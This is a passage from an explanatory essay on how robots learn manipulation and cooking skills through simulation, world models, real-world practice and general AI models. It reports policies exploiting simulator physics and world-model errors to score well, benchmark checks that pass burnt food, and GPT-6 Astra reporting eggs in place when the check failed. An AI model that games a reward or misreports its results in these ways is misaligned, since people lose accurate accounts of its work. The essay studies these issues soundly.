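where $d$ is the distance to the nearest sticker and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward falls. If $\alpha$ is 20 per metre, a fingertip 5 cm away earns 0.5 and one on the sticker earns 1. Moving the stickers from the sides of a box to its bottom edge changed how the robot picked it up, so a designer can specify a grip without describing any finger movements.

The reward alone wasn't enough. Training episodes also started from hand positions recorded while a person played with the simulated objects, with less than 30 seconds of recording per task. Three of ten training runs learned the handover with these starting positions, and none did without them. On the real robot, the best policies succeeded in 62.3% of grasping trials, 80% of box lifts and 52.5% of handovers. Lin and colleagues suspect that the handover did worst because it involves the most movement and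 they had used only ordinary domain randomization to deal with errors in the simulated physics.

The choice of sensors mattered as much as the physics. The real robot succeeded in 10 out of 10 grasps when it received a depth image and an estimate of the object's position, and in 2 out of 10 with the depth image alone. When lifting boxes, it succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts with both inputs and in none with the depth image alone.

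### Practising only what the robot already does

For each of eight tasks, Yu and colleagues start by training a policy to imitate 90 to 170 demonstrations they recorded on a real arm with a four-fingered hand. The policy generates an action by transforming random numbers in steps, so different random numbers produce different actions that a demonstrator might plausibly have taken.

They then scanned the scene, rebuilt it in a simulator and froze the policy. Reinforcement learning trained a second, smaller policy that picks the numbers $z$ for the frozen one:

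$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(o, z) + a_r$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $a$ is the action and $a_r$ is a small correction for precision. Apart from that correction, the robot can only do things that the frozen policy might already have done, but it can do them in different proportions. If demonstrators lifted a cup slowly nine times out of ten and quickly once, the robot may learn to lift it quickly every time. The more usual approach, a penalty for differing from the demonstrations, would pull it back towards the nine-to-one mixture.

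This made sparse rewards practical, because the copied policy already moves roughly the right way. The table lists three of the tasks and their success rates on the real robot. All tasks also had small penalties for fast or jerky movement, and the plate task had an extra reward for returning the arm to its starting position.

| Task | Condition for the reward | Copying only | After simulation | Trials |
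|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup | Cup reaches a height of 20 cm | 47% | 100% | 15 |
| Screw in a lightbulb | Bulb has turned more than one full rotation | 50% | 100% | 8 |
| Put a plate in a rack | Plate is in the slot at the right angle | 50% | 90% | 20 |

With eight trials, the interval for the lightbulb's 100% still reaches down to 68%. The averages over all eight tasks are stronger evidence:

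| Training in simulation | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (copying only) | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unrestricted reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for differing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections only | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Choosing $z$, plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Some real success rates are higher than the simulated ones because conditions varied more in the simulator than in the real tests. Unrestricted training in simulation made the real robot perform worse than it had before. On the lightbulb task, this training reached 99.8% success in simulation, but the real robot twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. In a task that required pushing a ball into a goal, the robot learned to strike the table and trap the ball in a way that only the simulator's contact physics allowed.

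The restriction works because the demonstrations come from the real world. When a person steers the arm around a barrier that the simulator lacks, the demonstration records the barrier's effect without anyone modelling it. But if the simulator leaves out sticking, and some demonstrations show a quick lift because those eggs happened not to stick, reinforcement learning will still favour the quick lift for every egg.

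The robot also can't learn a movement that its starting policy never makes. Yu and colleagues trained a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, and success rose from 22% to 67% because the policy sometimes pinched. The same training failed with a cup-grasping policy that never pinched. In another test, adding 40 demonstrations of fumbles and recoveries didn't improve the copied policy, but success after training in simulation was 100%, compared with 40% when the extra demonstrations were flawless. Demonstrations of lifting an egg might therefore work better if they included some torn whites and awkward recoveries as well as perfect lifts.

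In all these manipulation tasks, the objects keep their shape, or nearly so, and handling them doesn't change what they are made of. Success depends on positions and angles, so one line of code can check it in the simulator. Attempts are short, and the robot can pick the object up again after a failed one. One of the eight tasks was pouring, but the cup held a ping-pong ball instead of liquid.

### Rebuilding a real scene in a simulator

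Yu and colleagues' method is an example of *real-to-sim-to-real*, in which engineers copy a particular real scene into a simulator, let the robot practise there, and then have it use the learned skill in the original scene. The simulator only has to represent one particular counter and stove, rather than kitchens in general.

In RialTo (2024), an earlier version, a person scans the scene and records some demonstrations, and a policy learns to copy them from camera data. That policy runs in the simulated scene, where the software records its successes and the exact positions of objects. A second policy starts from these recordings and improves by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from them. A third policy learns to reproduce the second policy's behaviour from camera data alone, so it can run on the real robot.

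The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of RialTo for picking up a cube, a weak penalty produced dangerous movements and a strong one preserved the original mistakes. The best setting they found raised the success rate on the real robot from 30% to 60%. Across all eight tasks, their version did worse than plain copying (third row of the table above). But it controlled the robot differently from the original RialTo, and their tasks used a many-fingered hand, so these results don't show how well the original works on simpler grippers.

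More recent projects automate the rebuilding. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* generates simulated scenes, and policies trained on data from those scenes have worked on a real arm without further training. Adding a small amount of real data improved the policies further.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports the most ambitious results, though the company was presenting its own technology. It trained policies with no real-world training data, and they ran on real robots for an hour at a time without help. The tasks were plugging in cables, routing a power cord around a refrigerator, moving test tubes, and picking single markers or pencils out of a pile. Cables bend, so the results are not limited to rigid objects, and an hour without intervention is a harder test than ten short trials.

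However, World Labs doesn't give success rates for these tasks or name the rewards or learning algorithm, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from reinforcement learning. The claim of no real-world data applies only to training the policy, because the company records the real robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task to build each simulation.

World Labs uses its simulations to compare policies too. It tested each version of a policy for handing over a cube 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on a robot, and reports that the versions ranked in the same order in both. A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are wrong, as long as the errors are consistent. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in simulation and 20%, 40% and 60% in reality, every simulated rate is 20 points too high, but the ranking is the same.

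### Vedder's prediction

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that rebuilt scenes will become a standard part of how robots learn. Vedder bases this on the history of language models, which first learned to imitate text from the internet, then carefully chosen examples. Imitation left them with stubborn faults. A model that doesn't know an answer, for example, can still imitate a confident one. According to Vedder, reinforcement learning reduced such faults because it scores whether the final answer is right, and it now accounts for most of the computing used in training.

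Vedder places robots between the first two of these stages. They learn mainly by imitation, but they have no source of examples comparable to the internet, and they are unreliable. People can correct a robot's mistakes and add the corrections to its training data, but Vedder considers it untenable to do this for every new task. Robots will therefore need reinforcement learning, and Vedder is highly confident that it will take place in traditional simulators built from real scenes.

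Yu and colleagues' results support much of this. Their robot learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the scene. After the second stage, its success rate in the real world more than doubled without any further practice on the real robot. The experiments also show that the second stage can do harm if nothing restricts it.

The comparison with language models is weaker on one point, because a robot in a simulator practises on an imitation of its job, while a model that practises programming runs its code on a real computer.

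Vedder and World Labs also disagree about the simulator. World Labs says that a traditional simulator can't match reality across many tasks, and it combines simulation with a generative model that learns from data. Its success with cables is good evidence for rebuilding real scenes, but not for doing so with conventional physics simulation alone.

### Soft, wet and heated materials

Softness alone seems manageable in simulation. World Labs' results support this for cables, and a slicing motion found with the cutting simulator DiSECt reduced the force on a real knife. Cables are also easier to simulate because they behave nearly the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Engineers can bend a cable, compare it with its simulated copy, adjust the simulator's settings and repeat. Dough is harder because kneading changes it, so each test alters the properties they are trying to measure.

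How accurately a simulator must model a liquid depends on the task. For pouring water into a glass, it may not need to get the splash right, since the robot can watch the water level and stop pouring. A policy trained on many simulated liquids could learn to do that, provided the simulated level rises realistically. Raw egg in a hot pan is different because it thickens as it spreads, and where it stops determines the shape that the spatula has to get under.

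Heat is the hardest part of a scene to reproduce in simulation. A scan records the outside of an egg at one moment, but not its temperature inside. The usual way to check a simulated copy, which World Labs uses, is to perform the same actions in simulation and reality and compare the results. This works for a cube because engineers can repeat the test until the two agree, but each test with an egg uses up the egg, and the next one has a different size and starting temperature. If the simulated white sets 20 seconds early, the engineers can't tell from one trial whether the heat model is wrong or the real egg was unusually cold.

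Much of the meal could still fit Vedder's plan, because fetching things and washing up involve mostly solid objects, and engineers could scan the kitchen once and reuse the scan. They might approximate the cooked egg as a soft sheet with varying stiffness and stickiness, then let the robot practise lifting the simulated egg thousands of times. Restricting the robot to movements from real demonstrations would help prevent some of the errors caused by what the approximation leaves out.

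Cooking the egg to the right point requires more of the simulator, but perhaps not an exact forecast. Aljalbout and colleagues cite results in which a model that was accurate near good behaviour led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. A cooking simulator could therefore still be useful if it were wrong about an egg left on the heat for an hour. A robot that watches the egg also doesn't need to predict exactly when it will be done, as long as the simulated egg's appearance matches how cooked it is. If the simulated white turns opaque when a real one would still be raw underneath, the robot will learn to rely on the wrong sign, and varying the pan, the lighting and the size of the egg won't correct it.

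## Can the robot practise in a real kitchen or in a learned model of one?

In a real kitchen, the physics is always right, and nobody has to measure an egg's stiffness to make it set correctly. But every attempt takes time and uses food. Suppose a dish takes ten minutes per attempt, including cleaning, and the robot needs 10,000 attempts. Practice would then take 100,000 minutes, or 69 days without a break, and use 10,000 eggs at one per attempt. In simulation, 4,096 copies of the kitchen running at real speed would complete the same amount of practice in about 25 minutes.

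Researchers have tried to make real-world practice feasible by cutting the number of attempts needed and by dividing them among many robots. They have also moved some of the practice into world models, which learn from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show next.

### A cooked egg stays cooked

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that a robot practising outside a specially equipped laboratory has to learn from its own sensors, work out its own reward from them, and keep going without anyone resetting the scene.

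In a simulated experiment, a three-fingered hand had to learn to move an object to a target, with or without resets. When the hand received exact positions and a correct reward, it learned in about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without. When it received camera images instead, it learned in about 800,000 steps with resets and failed without them.

Even the runs that seemed to work without resets produced poor policies. Once the object reached the target, the hand got the most reward by leaving it there, so it got little practice with the object anywhere else. It scored well during training but badly when the researchers started it from new positions. A robot that has just plated an egg would have the same problem, because it would get the most reward by leaving the egg on the plate.

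Zhu and colleagues solved this by training a second policy, which took turns with the first and disturbed the scene. It was rewarded for reaching situations that the robot had rarely seen. A success classifier trained on example images supplied the reward for the task itself. This way, a real robot hand learned to turn a valve in 17 hours and to slide beads along a rod in five. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) add in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* that the experiments ran overnight with nobody involved.

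The method works because the robot can undo its actions, by turning a valve back or sliding a bead back. Cooking an egg is irreversible, so each new attempt needs a new egg. In a kitchen, a policy rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations would also reach many unwanted ones, such as oil spilled on the floor.

The robot can still practise some movements with less food. It could lift the same cooked egg repeatedly until it tears. If an egg survives ten lifts, 10,000 lifts use 1,000 eggs. Clay can replace food for other movements, as it did for SPARTA's robot. But the robot can't learn from clay or a cooked egg when to take a raw egg off the heat.

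Safety is a further problem. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of both 2020 accounts, told Imbue that a robot running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm at home would probably wave its arm around and break the window, then the dishes, then itself. Zhu and colleagues left safe operation to future work. Overnight training without supervision was reasonable for a small hand moving beads, but a random movement near a lit stove can start a fire, so somebody would have to stay in the room.

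### Learning in an afternoon

If somebody has to be there anyway, they can also help the robot learn. Luo, Xu and colleagues used this help to reduce training to a few hours in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. An operator also spends about five minutes steering the robot through examples of success and failure. This typically produces 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, enough to train a classifier that is right more than 95% of the time. The classifier supplies a sparse reward.

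The operator watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. Each policy update draws half its data from stored demonstrations and corrections and half from the practice sessions, so the algorithm can learn from successes from the start.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to keep their corrections short. If a person often takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the algorithm overestimates how promising the earlier situations were, because in the data they are followed by success even if the robot could not have recovered by itself.

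Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys took 6. The finished policies succeeded in every test, compared with an average of about 50% for policies trained only to copy a similar amount of human data. When the task was to flip an object in a pan, copying succeeded 46% of the time, and an hour of practice raised this to 100%.

But the object in the pan was solid, and a flip took about four seconds, so at most 900 attempts fit in an hour. For a dish that takes ten minutes, 900 attempts would take more than six days.

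### Making espresso for 13 hours

Physical Intelligence, a company that Levine co-founded, applied a similar approach to tasks that last several minutes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe its method, RECAP. It starts from a vision-language-action model that has already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert taking over to correct it, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward at each step is

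$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

A successful attempt therefore loses one point for each step before the last, and a failed attempt loses a further $C_{\text{fail}}$. The size of that penalty determines how much risk is worth taking to save time. Suppose a robot frying an egg acts ten times a second and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 5,000. Taking the egg off the heat 30 seconds early saves 300 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of failure by less than 6 percentage points.

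A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the remaining return from the camera images. For an attempt that is going well, this amounts to predicting how many steps are left. The software uses these predictions to calculate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better things went after the action than the network had predicted.

The advantage helps identify which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that grasps the portafilter at the wrong angle may struggle to insert it later. A good value function's prediction drops right after the bad grasp, so the grasp gets a low advantage even though the failure comes later.

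The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad. Each action has a text label marking its advantage as positive or negative, and human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot works by itself, the software gives the policy the positive label, and the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

After this training, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Practice on real robots more than doubled the espressos it made per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the most varied laundry. Each round of training took only 300 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, and 960 for cardboard boxes, 360 of them with human corrections. In another test, the researchers used two rounds of 600 attempts to stop the robot from folding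 a shirt with its collar facing down. It then succeeded 97% of the time.

Making espresso is the task most like cooking, but the machine does the part that is hardest for a robot. It heats the water and forces it through the coffee, so the robot never has to judge whether anything is cooked. An attempt counts as a success, regardless of how the coffee tastes, if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee.

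Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still label the attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene. Resets and other overhead can take up most of the training time. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a small network learns to adjust the large model's actions during the most delicate part of a task. Learning to plug in an Ethernet cable took two hours, but the robot spent only 15 minutes of that collecting data. Half of the trials with the final policy were faster than any human-controlled demonstration.

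*BEE* (2026) makes better use of the corrections, which may be consistent in one direction of movement but not in another. Someone guiding a plug into a socket, for example, might always line it up the same way but vary how fast they push. BEE estimates this variation and keeps the policy close to the corrections only where they are consistent. With the same amount of practice data, it reached an average success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for Physical Intelligence's small-network method.

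### Ninety-six robots and one policy

Several robots can pool their practice. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one policy for eight tasks, including brewing tea, mixing cocktails, making fruit juice and restocking shelves. The drinks took three to five minutes each, and the robots earned a reward only if they finished successfully. After practice that typically lasted a few hours, the policy succeeded 95% of the time on average. Reinforcement learning outperformed imitation most on the long tasks, where small errors have more time to build up.

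*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that used up to 96 robots. Human experts first demonstrate each task and correct the robots, which then learn only from their own attempts. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches all the robots' successful attempts for the most similar-looking moments, typically picking ten. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments, and never copies the failed attempt.

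On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data. The 95% intervals, 71% to 86% before and 94% to 99.5% after, do not overlap. On average, one of the robots had a fault every 22 minutes, but the others kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

People still labelled every attempt and reset every scene. With 96 robots, the 10,000 attempts at a ten-minute dish would take about 17 hours instead of 69 days, but they would still use 10,000 eggs. If a person takes two minutes to throw away the old egg and wipe the pan, the resets would take 333 hours of work, enough to occupy 19 people for the whole 17 hours.

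### Practising in predicted video

A world model takes recent camera images and a planned movement, then predicts the images that would follow. Once it is trained, the robot can practise in it without using real eggs. Unlike a physics simulator, even one built from a scan of a real kitchen, it learns from recordings. If those recordings show enough egg whites being pushed around, nobody has to measure how stiff an egg white is.

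Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, trained real robots this way. Each round of practice has three steps:

1. **Predict.** The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, starting from a moment in a real recording. A video model generates what the robot's cameras would show during those movements.
2. **Score.** A value network rates how close each predicted image is to a finished task.
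3. **Update.** The policy trains on the proposed movements, with a label for how good each sequence was. As in RECAP, the software later asks for the best kind.

The score for a sequence of $H$ movements is the average rating of the predicted images minus the rating of the current one:

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $\hat o_{t+k}$ is the predicted observation $k$ steps later, and $V$ is the rating. If the current image has a rating of 0.50 and four predicted images have ratings of 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64, the predicted images average 0.58 and the sequence scores 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08.

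The value network first learned to estimate how far into an attempt an image appeared. Yang and colleagues found that this made it insensitive to failures, since a failed attempt can look much like a successful one, so they also trained it on attempts with known outcomes. Without this added training, the success rate at sorting bricks fell from 70% to 35% in one set of tests.

The table gives the main results on real robots. All three methods started from the same vision-language-action model, and RECAP used the same recordings as RISE.

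| Training | Sorting bricks from a moving belt | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The comparison with RECAP is good evidence that practice in predicted video has some benefit beyond that of the recordings alone. The backpack result is also encouraging for food, because the robot had to handle soft fabric and clothes without anyone writing equations for them.

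Training the video model takes a lot of computing power. It trained for about a week on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, and adapting it to the tasks took another three days on eight. The model also had to run fast enough for the robot to practise in it. It generates 25 steps of video from several cameras in under two seconds, while the larger world model Cosmos needs more than ten minutes.

Real recordings were also necessary during practice. The success rate at sorting bricks was 5% when recordings made up 10% of the data used to update the policy, 50% when they made up 60%, and 30% when they made up 90%. The rate probably fell at 90% because the policy stayed too close to the behaviour in the recordings.

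### Eggs that never burn

Prediction errors build up because each new prediction starts from the last one. Suppose each short prediction has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance of avoiding one is about 90% over two predictions in a row, but only about 5% over 60. Yang and colleagues therefore never make more than two predictions in a row before returning to a real recording.

Predicting only the next few moments works well for a task like picking up a brick, where the effect of a bad movement is soon visible, but less well for frying. If the robot turns the burner up too high, the egg may look fine for the next minute, so a short prediction won't show the damage. The value network would have to predict from the current image that the egg will burn, and it can learn to do that only from real attempts in which eggs burned. A model given only images also can't distinguish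 two eggs that look the same but have different temperatures inside.

A policy can also learn to exploit the model's errors. Training favours the actions with the best predicted results, and an action can look good because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the robot compares 100 equally good actions, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-scoring action will look about 0.25 better than it is. If the model is always wrong in the same way, more practice makes the problem worse. For example, if the recordings contain only spatula flicks that worked, the model will predict an intact egg every time, and the robot will learn to flick even if most real eggs would tear.

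RISE limits this problem by starting from real moments, keeping predictions short and mixing in real data. But both the video and the score come from learned networks, so the policy has two sets of errors to exploit.

Accidents are especially hard to predict because recordings contain so few of them. If five of 10,000 recorded eggs burned, a model that never predicts burning is wrong about only 0.05% of them, so training does little to correct it. Its predictions may also be unreliable at heat settings that nobody used in the recordings. Yang and colleagues say their model can produce physically implausible results in rare situations. A robot practising in such a model could leave an egg on high heat without the simulated egg ever burning.

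Recordings of burnt eggs and small spills are fairly easy to add to the training data, because somebody can burn 100 eggs and pour oil over the counter on purpose. Nobody can do the same with a hundred kitchen fires. A model could learn what a fire looks like from online videos, but they don't include the robot movements that led to it.

### Levine's case for real data

In the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine argues against relying on substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers. Levine compares these substitutes to a spork, which is a poor spoon and a poor fork. They teach a robot only what works both in the substitute and in reality. A more capable model is better at distinguishing the substitute from reality, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over. Designers can hide the differences from the model,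 but this also hides information it could have used. Levine accepts substitute data as a supplement to real data but not as a replacement.

One reader objected in the comments on Levine's essay that a tennis player can build most of their skill through drills before facing strong opponents, and said the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another doubted that physical robots could do enough trial and error within weeks or months.

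The experiments support Levine's claim that real data is necessary, but they also show that substitutes can supply much of the practice. Yu and colleagues more than doubled their robot's real success rate by training it in a physics simulator, and RISE outperformed RECAP by training in predicted video. Both methods started from real demonstrations and did badly when training strayed too far from them. Hours of shared practice were enough for robot fleets to learn tasks lasting a few minutes, which partly addresses the second reader's point. None of those tasks involved judging when food was cooked.

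Levine expects the supply of real data to grow by itself once robots are useful enough for people to deploy. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), he describes a flywheel in which deployed robots collect experience at work and improve from it, which makes them more useful.

Rare failures are the hardest to learn about by practising in real kitchens. Suppose a cooking robot starts a fire once in 100,000 meals. A robot that cooks three meals a day would start one about every 91 years, so no laboratory would collect enough examples to learn from. *Learning while Deploying* argues that fixed sets of demonstrations miss such events and that a fleet of working robots will encounter them. At this rate, 10,000 robots would indeed start about two fires a week. But the fires would be in people's homes, and no company could keep the robots cooking while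 it waited for more data. Practice for emergencies will probably have to come from simulations or staged accidents. These may not need to be very accurate, because a robot can learn to turn off the burner and cover the pan without an exact prediction of how the flames would spread.

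## Do these limits explain what robots can and cannot do today?

If robots are limited by how hard tasks are to score and simulate, the skills they have learned through reinforcement learning should mainly be ones that are easy to score and simulate. They should have learned other skills by different methods, or not at all. The table gives rough ratings for eight skills.

| Skill | Scoring an attempt | Simulating it | How robots learned it |
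|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Easy: compare the robot's speed with the requested speed | Good | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
| Turning a block in the hand | Easy: measure the angle left to turn | Fair, because contact is approximate | Reinforcement learning in varied simulations |
| Grasping | Easy: check whether the gripper holds anything | Good for solid objects | Trial and error, on real robots or in simulation |
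| Racking a plate | Easy for position, harder for damage | Good | Copying people, then practice in simulation |
| Folding laundry | Moderate: a person usually judges | Fair to poor | Copying people, then practice on real robots |
| Peeling | Hard: an expert grades each peel | Poor | Copying people, then corrections based on the grades |
| Frying an egg | Hard: the inside is hidden and tastes differ | Poor | Copying people (scrambled eggs) or a set routine (omelettes) |
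| Seasoning | Hard: somebody has to taste the food | Very poor | Measured doses, adjusted using people's ratings |

The tasks at both ends of the table fit this pattern. Walking needs one short reward and a good model of the robot's own body, and robots learn it almost entirely in simulation. For peeling, frying and seasoning, robots relied on demonstrations, grades or a complete program from people, and did not practice in a simulator. Racking a plate falls in between. The robot first imitated people, then practiced in a simulated copy of the scene, which raised its success rate from 50% to 90%.

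These eight skills can't show which of the two limits matters more, because skills that are easy to simulate are usually easy to score as well. Telling the limits apart would require skills that are easy to simulate but hard to score, or the reverse. Setting a table attractively is one example, because it involves only solid objects but success is a matter of taste.

### Learning a skill and having it

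Laundry folding doesn't fit the pattern well. Cloth is hard to simulate, and people disagree about what counts as neatly folded, yet robots now do it in ordinary homes. In autumn 2026, the start-up Sunday placed its robot Memo in 20 homes where it had never worked. As 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions over several weeks. Sunday had trained the robot's model on data recorded from people and gave it no extra training for these homes.

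Memo worked without remote control for 99.8% of the time it spent on the task. This figure doesn't show how many garments ended up well folded, because time the robot spends folding a shirt badly by itself also counts. But a robot that often got stuck could hardly have reached 99.8%.

Plugs are an exception in the other direction, since inserting one can be harder than the table would predict. A plug is either in its socket or not, and both parts are solid, yet GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model that researchers connected to real robots, failed in all 11 attempts. Physical Intelligence's robot, however, learned to plug in an Ethernet cable after two hours of practice with a reward.

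A missing reward or a poor simulator takes away a robot's chance to learn a skill and improve it through practice. The robot can still get the skill from demonstrations, a hand-written program, or what a large model has learned elsewhere. In experiments, though, policies that only copied people often succeeded about half the time, and practice raised many of them to 90% or more.

The two limits therefore explain more about how robots learned their skills than about which skills they have. For cooking, they predict that robots can complete a recipe, though not reliably, and that their food won't improve with experience.

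### Robots without task-specific rewards

General AI models can be used to test this, because nobody writes a reward or builds a simulator for each task they attempt. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that a chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, pick up a plate from a counter and set it on a stove. It tested several robot bodies and concluded that models at the time still couldn't control a humanoid without a separately trained policy to handle the movements.

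OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that, unlike earlier general models, Astra was good at specifying exactly where a gripper should move. An OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

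*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report led by the Chinese company SenseTime, tests the model on 12 benchmarks and eight real robots. On the real robots, the model received no demonstrations, but people gave it written information such as joint limits and camera positions. A person judged each result.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing solid objects | 17 of 18 |
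| Folding cloth on one robot arm | 2 of 4 |
| Driving around to find things | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The 95% intervals are 74% to 99% for solid objects and 0% to 26% for plugs, so the difference is real. Four attempts at folding are too few to conclude much from. The order partly matches the earlier table, since placing solid objects went best, but the worst result came from inserting plugs, which is easy to score. Inserting a plug requires millimetre precision while two parts press against each other, which is hard with or without a written reward.

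Newer models have already improved on tasks with soft objects. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a test called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 real tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No AI model had done either before, and 143 earlier attempts to unfold the T-shirt had failed. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%.

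Ropes and T-shirts are hard to simulate, and XDOF didn't supply a reward for handling them. Their physics therefore doesn't prevent robots from having the skill. But the general models may have had more relevant training than the word "general" suggests.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one rating for each robot policy. The rating works like those in chess. If one policy rates $d$ points above another, its odds of getting the higher score on the same benchmark are

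$$10^{\,d/400}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. Over the two years to November 2026, the leader's odds of beating an older reference policy doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

General models control robots by writing code, so Playground checked whether better coding explains the rise. Across 21 language models, coding scores and robot ratings mostly rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, multiplying its odds by about nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher, multiplying its odds by about three. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction barely changed these gaps. Playground believes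 AI companies are now training their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this.

If Playground is right, that training may have included simulated robots and automatic rewards. The results would still show that a robot doesn't need a separate reward for every task, because XDOF didn't write any. But rewards and simulators may still matter, since the companies could have used them on thousands of other tasks.

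### High scores with retries and a paused clock

GPT-6 Astra did far better in simulation than on the real robots. Its simulation scores in the SenseTime-led tests were above 95% on several benchmarks and 81.9% on RoboDojo, a harder one. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 18 real tasks as well as 42 simulated ones, because simulation alone can't fully capture contact, motor errors and sensor noise.

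Before the test, the model could study demonstrations of each task and write itself notes and code, which raised its success rate on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. It also had up to ten times the usual number of steps, which roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo because it could notice a failed movement and try again.

Retries help most when a mistake leaves things much as they were, as when a block slips from the gripper. They help less when the mistake can't be undone, as with most mistakes in handling a raw egg. In one simulated task, the robot knocked over a cup, set it upright and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid stayed on the table and the attempt failed.

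The simulator also paused while the model computed its next movement, but a real pan on a stove would keep heating during those pauses. On RoboDojo, the usual step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, and the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing.

Scoring is still a problem for a model that learns without rewards, because it has to recognise when it has finished. While hanging up mugs in simulation, GPT-6 Astra took an image of a handle overlapping a peg as proof that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table. In another task, it moved four eggs from a basket to an egg holder and reported that they were in place, but the attempt failed the benchmark's check. A separate judge wouldn't necessarily do better. The SenseTime-led report cites tests in which vision-language models judging delicate assembly tasks were at most 60% accurate, when guessing would give 50%.

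### An egg that burned while the model was deciding

The researchers also built a simulated flat where time keeps running while the model decides what to do, and heat flows from the burner to the pan to the food. In one run, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg through the robot's head camera and correctly chose to turn the burner off once the egg had set. That decision took 8 seconds. By the time the robot had turned the burner off, the egg had been set for about 90 seconds and had charred, and the heat left in the pan kept charring it.

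The model judged this egg correctly but acted too slowly, so a faster model might have saved it, but a better reward for judging eggs would not have. A slow model can compensate only by starting early. If it needs 90 seconds to turn off a burner, it has to predict when the egg will set and begin 90 seconds before then. A good cooking simulator, or a lot of practice with real eggs, could teach it to make such predictions.

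This was a single simulated egg, and the simulation's designers decided how a set egg looks. A real egg white can look set while still raw underneath, so a real egg may be harder to judge.

Some existing checks would have passed the charred egg. A bacon-cooking task in the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark ends in success as soon as every slice counts as cooked, even if slices are burnt or the stove is still on.

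The SenseTime-led report sketches a better check for a robot that somebody asks for breakfast before leaving in 15 minutes. The breakfast has a quality $q$, which is 0.5 for toast, 0.8 for toast and an egg, and 1 for toast, an egg and coffee. Its value stays at 1 if the robot serves it within 15 minutes, then falls steadily to 0 at 30 minutes. Multiplying the two gives

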